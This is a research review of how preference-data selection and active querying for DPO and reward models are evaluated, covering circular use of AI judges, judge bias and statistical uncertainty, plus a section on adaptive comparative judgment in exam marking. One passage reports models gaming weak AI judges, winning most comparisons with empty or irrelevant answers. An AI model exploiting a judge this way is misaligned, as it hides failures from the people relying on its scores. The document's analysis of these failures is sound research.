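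Deng and colleagues tried almost the same selection and found it harmful. Training on the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative implicit margins, after removing outliers, gave a win rate of 37%, compared with 83% for random pairs. In the difficulty-based study, training on the UltraFeedback pairs with the smallest margins worked slightly better than training on random pairs. The studies used different selecting models, kept different shares of the data and trained different models, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. It is hard to say what a small or negative implicit margin means until someone runs both selecting models on the same pool.

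Beating the full data also does little to show which theory of useful pairs is right. One rival rule that Deng and colleagues tested keeps pairs whose responses score nearly the same on a measure of fit to the prompt. With the instruction-trained Llama model on Llama-UltraFeedback, that rule also beat the full data, 35.0% to 32.3%.

An overall score can also hide a large loss in one category. Training a reward model on the tenth of the Skywork dataset selected by difficulty raised its accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat questions from 69% to 78%, but lowered its accuracy on reasoning from 84% to 61%. A random tenth scored 63% on reasoning. The study reports that its subsets beat the full data in over 67.5% of cases, but in its main table of reward-model results they do so in 11 of 20. On the overall score, the subsets beat the full data on only one of the four datasets, SHP.

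### How much could be chance

On a benchmark with 805 questions, a win rate of 30% has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 805), or about 1.6 points. The standard error of the difference between two models would be about 2.3 points if their errors were independent, but it is somewhat smaller in practice because both models answer the same questions. Results also vary between training runs, because a different random seed changes the order of the data and a different random subset changes the baseline. Measuring this variation requires repeated runs.

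Deng and colleagues didn't repeat their runs or test for significance because they considered such experiments "typically costly and relatively robust". Chance could produce several of their individual gains. Seven gains in seven comparisons would still be unlikely if selection made no difference, although the comparisons aren't independent, since they share test questions and some share the selected pairs. The advantage when GPT-4 is the judge is probably real, but its size in any one setting is uncertain.

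Guo and colleagues report a standard error of 1 to 2 points for their scores but don't say whether it includes variation between training runs. They call 37.0% "significantly higher" than 36.5%, but this half-point difference is well within that error. If the errors were independent, reliably detecting such a difference would take more than 100,000 questions. The subset model also led by 1.8 points on the length-controlled win rate and by 1.2 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. All three leads come from the same two trained models, so they aren't independent confirmations. The results support the weaker claim that training on the selected tenth worked about as well as training on all the data.

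RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The shortfall of 0.6 points on Anthropic's data could easily be chance, while the lead of 2.5 points over random choice is about two standard errors of the difference. The claim that 10% to 15% is the best share to keep calls for the same caution, because on SHP, a dataset of human preferences, accuracy was between 69.8% and 71.1% at every share from 10% to 100%. It fell clearly only at a share of 5%, to 62.8%.

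### The 1.8% result and the part people played

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report that an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of a 16-million-pair mixture, had a higher average on six benchmarks than the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. This doesn't show that a subset matches its own pool, because the earlier model was trained on other data, not on all 16 million pairs. The 1.8% figure also comes from one point in a single training run on data that had already been curated. Liu and colleagues found that adding more curated data kept improving their models.

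Adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of several dozen public datasets. The best of these models averaged 69.4 over seven benchmarks, while a model trained on all the datasets combined averaged 68.9.

In the first stage of curation, annotators checked labels with the help of search engines and AI assistants, but made the final decision themselves. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the human-checked pairs as examples. Finally, a reward model trained on the human-checked pairs helped decide which of the remaining millions of pairs to keep. Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

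In a test of one round of this process, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The gain from human filtering also depended on the annotators' instructions and tools. It was 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and 3.2 when they followed the full procedure. The sets of pairs in that comparison differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them, so the 0.4-point gain may be due to chance. After eight rounds, the version with human guidance scored 79.0 and a version without it scored 74.2.

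The small subset therefore depended on a lot of human work, and the most effective part was deciding whether labels were right. This fits the earlier example, in which removing bad labels brought a subset closer to people's preferences than a random subset of the same size.

### How one model's taste can enter twice

Asghari and colleagues used the same reward model for the training labels and the final scores. None of these studies did, but there are less obvious links between their labels and scores.

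| Experiment | Source of the labels | Source of the selection signal | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margins, UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Skywork reward model; small model trained on 2,000 of the labels | GPT-4 |
| Largest margins, Llama-UltraFeedback | PairRM | Skywork reward model; small model trained on 2,000 of the labels | GPT-4 |
| Highest variance, half of the prompts | Skywork reward model | Skywork reward model | GPT-4 Turbo |
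| Highest variance, a tenth of UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Skywork reward model | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Smallest margins, Anthropic's data | People | Llama 3 8B before and after preference training | RewardBench |

Guo and colleagues describe the UltraFeedback labels as human, but the labels are based on scores from GPT-4. The difficulty-based study correctly lists the dataset as synthetic. It also lists Skywork's preference data as synthetic, and the Skywork reward model was trained on that data.

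The evaluation in the first row is the most circular. GPT-4 scored the responses, and a small model trained on 2,000 of the resulting labels produced margins that helped select the pairs showing GPT-4's preferences most clearly. GPT-4 then judged the model trained on those pairs. The full-data model also learned from GPT-4's labels, but from all of them, including the close calls. A subset model could therefore win by learning GPT-4's preferences more precisely, even if people saw no improvement.

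Deng and colleagues also tried each margin separately, which gives a rough check. On UltraFeedback, the small model's margin alone did almost as well as the combined method, while the Skywork margin alone did worse than training on the full data. On Llama-UltraFeedback, where the small model had learned from PairRM's labels instead of GPT-4's, the Skywork margin did better. A shared judge would produce this pattern. But the small model's margin also beat the Skywork margin on Anthropic's data, which people had labeled, so its advantage may simply come from having trained the small model on the same pool.

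Length is the obvious feature that could affect both selection and judging, but it explains little here. Deng and colleagues repeated the process over three rounds, keeping a quarter of the new pairs each time. Their Llama base model wrote shorter answers than the one trained on all the pairs, yet had a higher length-controlled win rate (32.3% against 29.0%). In the difficulty-based study, a reward model trained on the longest tenth of the Skywork pairs scored 73.0% on RewardBench, compared with 71.9% for a random tenth and 75.9% for the study's own selection. Choosing by length alone therefore gave just over a quarter of the gain, although the responses in the study's selection were about 7% longer than average.

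Style is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gains. Guo and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both used the Skywork reward model, which Liu and colleagues tested on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates substance from presentation. The model picked the better response 74% of the time when both responses had the same style, but only 49% of the time when the worse response had the more polished style. Some of the largest margins may therefore reflect formatting more than content. Suppose that training on such pairs makes a model format its answers on an extra 20% of prompts, and that the judge picks the formatted answer 65% of the time when quality is equal. The model would then win 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 50% = 53% of comparisons with an equally good rival. Several of the reported gains are about this size, and length control would not remove such an effect.

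Liu and colleagues also checked how often people agreed with a reward model when it disagreed with an existing label. People agreed with an earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model 57% of the time, and with the new pipeline's combined reward models 92% of the time. The annotators worked for the same company and the pairs came from a different pool, so these figures may not carry over to UltraFeedback. But they suggest that filtering with an ordinary reward model removes many good labels along with the bad ones.

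### Whether the benchmarks predict what people prefer

A benchmark score could still be useful if it predicted human preference. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested this with nine reward models that were popular at the time and ranked high on RewardBench. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers paired its highest-scoring response to each prompt with a lower-ranked one and trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models and a few others.

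The best predictor of these results was how often a reward model agreed with people in a separate set of 16,038 votes. Across all their measures, Frick and colleagues report correlations of up to about 0.8 with the trained models' ratings. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with those ratings.

One of the nine was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model of unspecified version. The language model trained on its choices was rated 1176, and the starting model 1178, so a reward model can rank near the top of RewardBench and still bring no gain that voters notice. The language model trained with the best reward model was rated 1216, which means that people would prefer it to the starting model about 55% of the time.

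With only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and trying many measures makes the best one look better than it is. The reward models also all came from the top of RewardBench, so their scores vary little. The benchmark could distinguish good models from bad ones even if it can't rank the best. Frick and colleagues used one starting model and one training method, and newer reward models have overtaken all nine.

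Liu and colleagues later found a similar pattern when they compared 31 open reward models. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on newer benchmarks didn't consistently improve. Two of the models, the older Skywork model and a new one half its size, scored almost the same on RewardBench (93.1 and 93.4) but differed on the human votes collected by Frick and colleagues (62.2 and 69.5). Llama models trained with them differed in the same direction, averaging 31.6 and 38.2 on four language model benchmarks, although AI judges again did most of the final scoring.

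The choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking of datasets. When Liu and colleagues tried public datasets one by one, a collection of 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes produced the best reward model on the human votes (69.4%) but one of the weaker ones on RewardBench (74.5%). Infinity-Preference produced the best model on RewardBench (88.1%), but that model scored only 62.8% on the human votes. The Chatbot Arena collection had an advantage because its votes and the test votes come from the same site. Even so, a half-point difference on RewardBench between a subset and the full data is very weak evidence of which one people would prefer.

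AI judges compare whole language models more reliably when the models differ a lot. Frick and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched only about 68% of individual votes, but its ranking of 20 well-known models had a correlation of 0.96 with the voters' ranking. Errors on single answers largely cancel out when the differences between models are large. But a model trained on a subset and one trained on the full data usually start from the same weights and learn from overlapping data, so the true difference is small and a judge's slight bias toward one style can decide the result.

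### Independent judges and human-labelled benchmarks

Using several independent judges would weaken the objection about a shared judge. If a subset model wins under judges with different preferences, one judge's quirk can't explain the result. Deng and colleagues apply a similar idea to selection. Their two margins are only weakly correlated, so a pair that ranks high on both is less likely to do so because of one model's error.

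Judges whose errors are independent are hard to find. Guo and colleagues report two benchmarks, but GPT-4 Turbo judges both. According to Liu and colleagues, 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench share a base model or have very similar training data. If three judges each matched 67% of human votes and erred independently, their majority would match almost 75%. Frick and colleagues combined several AI judges and reached 68.6%, less than a percentage point above the best single judge. Either the judges make many of the same mistakes or they are already close to the limit set by disagreement among voters, and in both cases adding more judges would improve agreement little.

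Benchmarks built on human labels give stronger evidence because they don't rely on an AI to judge the results of training on an AI's labels. The strongest such evidence is for the human-guided curation of Liu and colleagues. Their final 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 26 million curated pairs, matched 77.3% of the votes collected by Frick and colleagues, while the 70-billion-parameter model it was meant to beat matched 64.2%. On the company's own held-out human labels, it agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. The 13-point lead on Frick and colleagues' votes is far too large to be sampling error, though some of it could come from training on Chatbot Arena votes if the 40 or more public sources in the training pool include them.

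The experiments that trained language models on a tenth of the data include no comparable result. Using the trained models' implicit rewards to predict existing human votes would take little compute and would show whether the subset model had learned people's preferences better than the full-data model. But like any held-out labels, the votes can't show whether people prefer the new answers that the subset model writes.

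## Active selection compared with random choice under several AI judges

Researchers who test active querying during training need labels for responses the model has just written, which existing datasets don't contain. Most have an AI judge label the new pairs, and many use the same judge to score the finished model. The judge then affects both what the model learns and how well it appears to have learned it. When researchers tried one selection rule with several judges, the rule appeared to help with some and do harm with others.

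### A rule that looks for confident mistakes

The rule comes from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024). In each round, the current model writes two responses to each of several thousand prompts, and GPT-4 labels the 128 pairs with the largest implicit reward margins. A large margin means the model is confident about which response is better. If GPT-4 picks the other response, DPO makes a large correction, so the rule works best while many of the model's confident predictions are wrong. One version first shortlists prompts by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible responses.

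Muldrew and colleagues tested the rule on two models with fewer than a billion parameters, repeating each experiment nine times. One model completed film reviews and the other summarised Reddit posts. With 256 labels, the film-review model beat its starting version 82% of the time under the rule and 76% under random choice. With 768 labels, the figures were 90% and 88%. With 512 labels, the summaries beat human-written ones 60% of the time under the rule and 56% under random choice. Adding entropy to the margin rule helped a little on film reviews but not consistently on summaries.

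Muldrew and colleagues used GPT-4 for both the labels and the scores because they considered human judgments impractical for so many runs. They chose it over GPT-3.5 after asking each model twice about the same 50 pairs. GPT-4 repeated its answer more than 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 only about 60%. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a judge that always picked the longer response would get a perfect score.

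### The same rule with six judges

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues tested the version with entropy on newer models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new responses as it trains. At each step, the program chose pairs either actively or at random. A judge labelled the pairs, and apparently the same judge later compared the finished model's responses with those it gave before DPO. The judges were a small DeBERTa reward model, the safety-trained Beaver-7B, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and three sizes of GPT-5.

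The table gives the win rate with active selection minus the win rate with random choice, in percentage points. Each figure compares the averages of three runs.

| Task | Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | +22.8 | −1.2 | +18.5 |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | +1.2 | +0.3 | +21.0 |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | −4.4 | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | −7.0 | −18.7 | −3.4 |
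| Helpfulness | DeBERTa | −4.6 | −1.3 | −11.3 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | −20.5 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | −36.8 | −11.2 | −15.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | +7.5 | +18.9 | +3.0 |

On UltraFeedback, random choice beat active selection for all three models when DeBERTa was the judge, but lost for all three when Skywork was. Some of that reversal comes from single runs that went badly wrong. The results for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness are steadier. Active selection and random choice were about equal with the first three judges, but with GPT-5-mini active selection was 18.7 points behind, a gap more than 15 times the standard deviation between runs. Other settings may have changed along with the judge, because those listed for GPT-5 judges include a learning rate one fifth as high and twice the maximum text length.

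Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection brings no consistent gain, but with the GPT-5 judges it lost to random choice in all six comparisons. Three of these used Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, where random choice led by 4 to 7 points. The full GPT-5 chose the actively trained model over its starting version only 49.0% of the time, so this judge detected no improvement from the training. With random choice, the figure was 54.7%.

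Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of querying and updating, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random choice. This is a long delay when an AI provides labels within seconds. The extra three minutes would matter much less if people spent ten minutes on each pair, provided that active selection reduced the number of pairs they had to judge.

### High win rates from damaged models

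A model's win rate can rise while its responses become useless. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver as judge, the win rate had risen from 50% to over 70% by step 500, but all 16 sampled responses were empty, down from an average of 206 characters. When asked what naphthalene does, a Llama model trained with DeBERTa as judge said that an election hadn't been rigged.

To detect such damage, Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. They report that models trained with DeBERTa often won more than 90% of comparisons while losing more than 10 points of accuracy, but the averages in their tables are less extreme. The two combinations with DeBERTa that lost more than 10 points, Llama and Gemma on harmlessness with random choice, had average win rates of 74% and 79%. Among the combinations that averaged above 90%, the largest loss was 5.3 points, for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness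 with random choice. The Llama average is also misleading, because its three runs had a standard deviation of 39 points, which is possible only if one scored about 29% and the others far higher.

Gemma-2B on harmlessness is the main exception to the negative result. With random choice, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with Beaver as judge and about 12 with DeBERTa, but it hardly changed with active selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may prevent collapses in fragile models, even if it doesn't make training more efficient.

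The other results only weakly support this idea. Across the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six with random choice and in three with active selection. In each case, the mean and standard deviation suggest that one of the three runs lost between 26 and 31 points. That would be six collapses in 81 runs with random choice and three in 81 with active selection, a difference that could easily be chance. One of the collapses with active selection occurred with Llama on UltraFeedback with DeBERTa as judge, where random choice was stable. Collapses also explain several of the largest differences in win rate in the table.

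Oh and colleagues point out that they tested only one selection method, on two datasets and on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They don't list the lack of human raters as a limitation.

### A large gain from a wide pool of responses

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion about active selection. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 open models with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters. An ensemble of 20 small networks estimated each response's reward and how uncertain that estimate was. The selection method then chose two responses, and a large Qwen model scored both from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The response with the higher average became the preferred one.

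They introduced two methods for selecting pairs of responses that differ greatly in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling, or DRTS, draws a plausible reward for each response from its range of uncertainty and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB chooses the pair in which one response would be most likely to win under the most favourable estimates. For example, if response A's reward lies between 1 and 3 and response B's between −1 and 0, the largest plausible difference is 3 − (−1) = 4.

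Melikidze and colleagues used the pairs to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows percentage-point gains over the starting model after training on about 60,000 pairs.

| Selection method | Responses scored per prompt | Fine-tuned model, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
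| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Always the same small and large Qwen models | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| Infomax | 2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| DRTS | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |

In fine-tuning, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than 60,000 random pairs. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random choice came from AlpacaEval 2, the only one of the four benchmarks that measures preference. But DRTS also led by 3.1 points on mathematics problems, which can be scored without an AI judge. It led overall by 4.7 to 8.1 points on all four collections of prompts that Melikidze and colleagues tried.

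The advantage for reward models is less certain. Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 settings for each active method and kept the one that scored best on the benchmark, while random choice had no settings to tune. When they repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the average gains were 27.7 points for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 27.8 reported for random choice. The repeats may have used settings chosen for fine-tuning, which could have lowered the reward-model scores. DeltaUCB also beat random choice on all four prompt collections, by 2.3 to 6.1 points, so it may have a real but modest advantage. For fine-tuning, the repeats averaged 11.4 and 10.1 points, still far above random choice.

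Double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice on both measures, although it was the best method in the simulations of Dwaracherla and colleagues. It looks for the best responses, so it tends to pair two good ones. Such pairs help a reward model pick the best of 100 responses, as in those simulations, but they give DPO little contrast to learn from.

### Why the results conflict

The response pool is probably the main reason. In the pairs DRTS chose, the judge's scores averaged 4.75 for the preferred response and 1.97 for the other, compared with 4.52 and 3.56 in random pairs. When Melikidze and colleagues limited the pool to the 15 largest models, the benefit of fine-tuning on DRTS pairs fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. It was 7.3 points with the 15 smallest models and 9.0 with the five largest and five smallest together. In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, a single model wrote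 all the responses to a prompt, which means few pairs would have differed as much in quality.

A wide enough pool may also make active selection unnecessary. The method that always paired responses from the same two Qwen models, with 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, assumed the larger model's response was better. It needed no labels and produced the best fine-tuned model, but a much worse reward model.

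The selection rules also use different models to predict gaps in quality. Oh and colleagues took their margins from the model being trained, which starts with a margin of zero for every pair and has to learn from the labels it collects. Melikidze and colleagues built their ensemble on a Skywork reward model that had already learned from millions of preference pairs. Those pairs don't count towards the label budget, so the method's savings partly reflect earlier labelling.

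*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reported a gain without such a varied pool. Its method estimates how training on each pair would change the model's parameters, and chooses pairs whose effects differ most from those of pairs already chosen. In each round, the model being trained wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the method selected 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. It generally earned higher rewards than random choice with Llama-2, Gemma and Qwen models. The rule of Muldrew and colleagues did well on Gemma but worse than random choice on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues suggest that once the model has improved, the pairs with the largest margins are mostly ones it already ranks correctly.

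This result is hard to compare with the others because of the judge. Lin and colleagues used DeBERTa reward models both to label the pairs and to score the trained models' responses to 100 test prompts. For one of their two tasks, long-form question answering, they used the same reward model that Oh and colleagues included as a weak judge. Lin and colleagues measured average reward and win rate, which wouldn't necessarily reveal a collapse like those Oh and colleagues found. Collapse is less likely with only 50 new labels per round, but no benchmark result rules it out.

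Oh and colleagues attribute their result to the strength of modern base models, which may need so little steering that random pairs are enough. Lin and colleagues also note that selection methods tend to differ less on larger models. But strong base models would explain a tie between selection and random choice better than they explain selection's losses with GPT-5 as judge. Melikidze and colleagues found a large gain from selection with an 8-billion-parameter model, so a strong base model doesn't always make selection useless.

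Label budgets may also explain some of the difference. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 labels, when their lead on film reviews was already shrinking. Oh and colleagues' training settings imply about 10,000 labelled pairs, by which point there may be few confident mistakes left for a selection rule to target.

The training algorithm also matters. When Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with SimPO, a related method, random pairs gave a gain of 16.6 points and DRTS pairs gave 18.1. The 1.5-point difference is no larger than the standard deviation between SimPO runs. Random pairs with SimPO also did better than DRTS pairs with DPO, but only with a large dataset.

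Nobody has tested how much of the conflict comes from the judge alone. Testing this would require keeping the pool, selection rule and model fixed, training once with each judge's labels, and having every judge score every trained model. Melikidze and colleagues found that a judge's benchmark score is a poor guide to how useful its labels are. A Skywork reward model scored 83.9 on RewardBench 2, compared with 74.4 for their Qwen judge, but in early experiments the Skywork labels produced much worse fine-tuned models.

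### What agreement among AI judges tells us about people

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide the same information is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

In up to 28% of their comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found that ignoring the judges' shared errors made one system look significantly better than another when it wasn't. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even lower number of effectively independent judges, 2.0 to 2.4 out of nine, and found that the best single judge did better than the panel.

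Different kinds of judge can still share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and general language models agreed with each other more than with human labels. Judges can also share errors with the models they score. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. In Melikidze and colleagues' study, the Qwen judge was one of the 30 models that wrote responses, and seven of the other 29 were also Qwen models.

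The selection studies therefore contain fewer independent judges than they seem. The three GPT-5 models all favoured random choice on UltraFeedback, but they come from one developer and probably share much of their training. Oh and colleagues took a judge from Skywork's second generation of reward models, Zhao and Jun took one of their two judges from it, and Melikidze and colleagues based their selection method on it. If these Skywork models overvalue a polished style, the error could appear in all three studies.

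An AI judge's agreement with people also depends on which people researchers ask. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, so random error doesn't explain the gap. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did. A panel of AI judges could therefore agree with experts about a selection method and still not predict what ordinary users would prefer.

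Active selection can increase the bias in a judge's labels even if the judge is accurate on average. Suppose the judge overstates people's preference for long answers by 10 percentage points on factual questions and understates it by 10 on casual requests. The errors cancel in a pool with equal numbers of each. If a selection rule takes 80% of its pairs from factual questions and 20% from casual requests, the labels overstate the preference by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points.

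In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a selection method that allows for bias in AI judges and combines their labels with a smaller number of human ones. They tested it with 17 judges on Chatbot Arena data, measuring how far the behaviour implied by the learned reward was from that implied by a reference model fitted to separate human votes. The method reduced this distance by 59% compared with random choice, but barely improved accuracy in predicting held-out human votes (58.27%, compared with 58.22% for random choice). Selection by entropy did worse than random choice on both measures.

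Disagreement among judges is easier to interpret than agreement. If the ranking of two methods reverses when the judge changes, then for any particular group of people, at least one judge is a poor guide to their preferences. The results of Oh and colleagues are strong evidence of such reversals. They are also fairly good evidence that active selection doesn't learn an AI judge's preferences more efficiently than random choice. When the same judge provides both the labels and the scores, a method that learns its preferences faster should score higher, yet active selection had no consistent advantage.

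Human raters would be unlikely to prefer the empty responses that won over 70% of comparisons with Beaver as judge. If random choice does cause more collapses, people would penalise it more heavily than Beaver did, which is another reason they could still favour active selection.

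## Pair selection checked by further human judging in exam marking

Researchers in educational assessment also choose which pairs people compare, and some have tested their selection methods by having people judge the same work again. In comparative judgment, an examiner decides which of two pieces of work is better instead of marking each one. A program then places all the work on one scale, usually by fitting a Bradley–Terry model with a quality parameter for each piece. In the adaptive version, the program uses its current estimates to choose the next pairs. Early adaptive studies reported very high reliability, but further judging showed that the adaptive selection had inflated the figure.

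### From choices between essays to a scale

The main argument for comparing work instead of marking it is that a strict examiner and a lenient one may give an essay different marks but still agree that it is better than another. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes an adaptive system developed at Goldsmiths, University of London. In a trial reported in 2009, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of design and technology portfolios, less than 6% of the possible pairs.

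The program worked in rounds and chose the first pairs at random. In the next three rounds, it matched portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, it re-estimated every portfolio's quality at the end of each round and searched for pairs about 0.67 logits apart. A logit is the unit of the Bradley–Terry scale, and a difference of 0.67 gives the better portfolio odds of about 2 to 1 of winning. Such a comparison provides about 90% as much information as one between two equally good portfolios.

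The usual measure of quality for the finished scale is the scale separation reliability, or SSR:

SSR = (variance of the estimates − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimates.

SSR is the share of the variance in the estimates that the model doesn't attribute to estimation error. In the Goldsmiths trial, the estimates had a standard deviation of almost 3 logits and a typical standard error of 0.67, which gives an SSR of 0.95. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) reported an SSR of 0.97 for 564 geography essays compared by 23 teachers and examiners.

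If the variance and standard errors are right, the SSR is also roughly the correlation we should expect between this scale and a second one built from the same number of new comparisons. Researchers can therefore test an SSR of 0.95 by asking people to judge the work again and checking whether the two scales correlate at about 0.95.

### How adaptive pairing stretches the scale

The SSR rises if the standard errors shrink or if the estimates spread out. Adaptive pairing is meant to shrink the standard errors, but it can also spread the estimates further apart than the essays' true quality levels are.

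Suppose all the essays in a pool are equally good, so every comparison is a coin toss. One essay happens to win six of its first eight comparisons, against opponents rated as average. The model places it log(6/2), or 1.1 logits, above the average. The essay then wins four of its next eight comparisons.

With random pairing, we can treat the new opponents as average too. The essay has now won 10 of 16 comparisons, so its estimate falls to log(10/6), or about 0.5, which is closer to the true value of 0. An adaptive program would match it with other essays rated near 1.1, which were also lucky. The essay would again win half of its new comparisons, but the model predicts that result for an essay at 1.1, so the estimate stays at 1.1 and the error is not corrected.

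The standard error is about 0.5 with both random and adaptive pairing. If every essay had strayed this far, half upwards and half downwards, random pairing would give a variance of 0.26 and an average squared standard error of 0.27. The SSR would be about zero, which is correct because the essays don't differ. With adaptive pairing, the variance would be 1.21 and the average squared standard error 0.29, so the SSR would be 0.76.

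The same thing happens when essays do differ. Hamilton and Tawn point out that when judges compare two strong essays, one has to win, and the model then rates the winner very highly because it beat another strong essay. Enough further comparisons would correct this, but most exam studies stop after 10 to 20 per essay.

Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, showed the inflation in simulations in 2015. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports that adaptive pairing could produce an SSR above 0.8 from entirely random data. *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments* (De Vrindt, Van den Noortgate and Debeer, 2022) cites a less extreme case, in which a true reliability of 0.70 could appear as an SSR of 0.95. The paper also notes that organisers often stop judging when the SSR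 reaches a target, so an inflated value can lead them to stop too soon.

Alastair Pollitt, who had developed the adaptive method, objected that Bramley's simulations didn't resemble real assessments. But Pollitt's own simulations used the spread of quality found in earlier adaptive studies. If adaptive pairing stretches the scale, as Bramley argued, those studies would have exaggerated the spread, so simulations based on them couldn't settle the dispute.

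### The same essays judged adaptively and at random

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, looked for the same inflation in human judgments. They used 150 essays from the English Language GCSE, an exam taken in England at about 16. One group of examiners judged adaptively chosen pairs, and another judged random pairs. Judges from the adaptive group also compared 20 of the essays in nearly every possible pairing. The table combines design details from Hamilton and Tawn with reliabilities from the 2018 journal version of the study.

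| | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | Nearly all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 150 | 150 | 20 |
| Judges | 18 | 16 | 17 |
| Comparisons per essay | 14.4 | 13.3 | 17 |
| Total comparisons, approximately | 1,080 | 1,000 | 170 |
| Standard deviation of the estimates, in logits | 4.65 | 1.77 | not reported |
| SSR | 0.97 | 0.72 | not reported |

The difference in SSR came mostly from the spread of the estimates. The figures in the table imply a typical standard error of about 0.8 logits for adaptive pairs and 0.9 for random ones. With its own standard errors but the random study's spread, the adaptive study would have had an SSR of about 0.79.

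Vitello and Bramley could measure the stretch using the 20 essays compared in nearly every possible pairing, because earlier results had almost no influence on which of these essays were paired. De Vrindt and colleagues cite a factor of 0.391, apparently the spread from these comparisons divided by the spread from the adaptive ones. Correcting for the stretch reduced the adaptive reliability from 0.97 to 0.82 in the 2017 presentation and to 0.84 in the journal version. The judges came from the adaptive study, so these comparisons tested how that study paired essays but not whether other examiners would agree with its judges.

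The corrected figure is still higher than the 0.72 for random pairs. But Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, found no sign of this advantage when they compared both scales with the same pupils' other English results. The adaptive scale had rank correlations of 0.512 with coursework marks and 0.578 with English Literature results, compared with 0.572 and 0.611 for the random scale. Vitello and Bramley also found slightly higher correlations for the random scale when they used the marks of the Principal Examiner, the senior examiner for the paper.

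If two scales measure the same thing, their correlations with an outside measure should be proportional to the square roots of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.97 for the adaptive scale and 0.72 for the random one, the adaptive correlations should have been 16% higher than the random ones, or about 0.66 and 0.71. Even if the adaptive reliability were only 0.84, they should have been about 0.62 and 0.66. The observed correlations were lower than both predictions.

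The results don't show that random pairing was better. A correlation of this size from about 125 pupils has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so chance could explain the random scale's lead. The two scales also came from different groups of examiners, and one group may have judged better than the other. But neither comparison supports the large advantage that an SSR of 0.97 implies.

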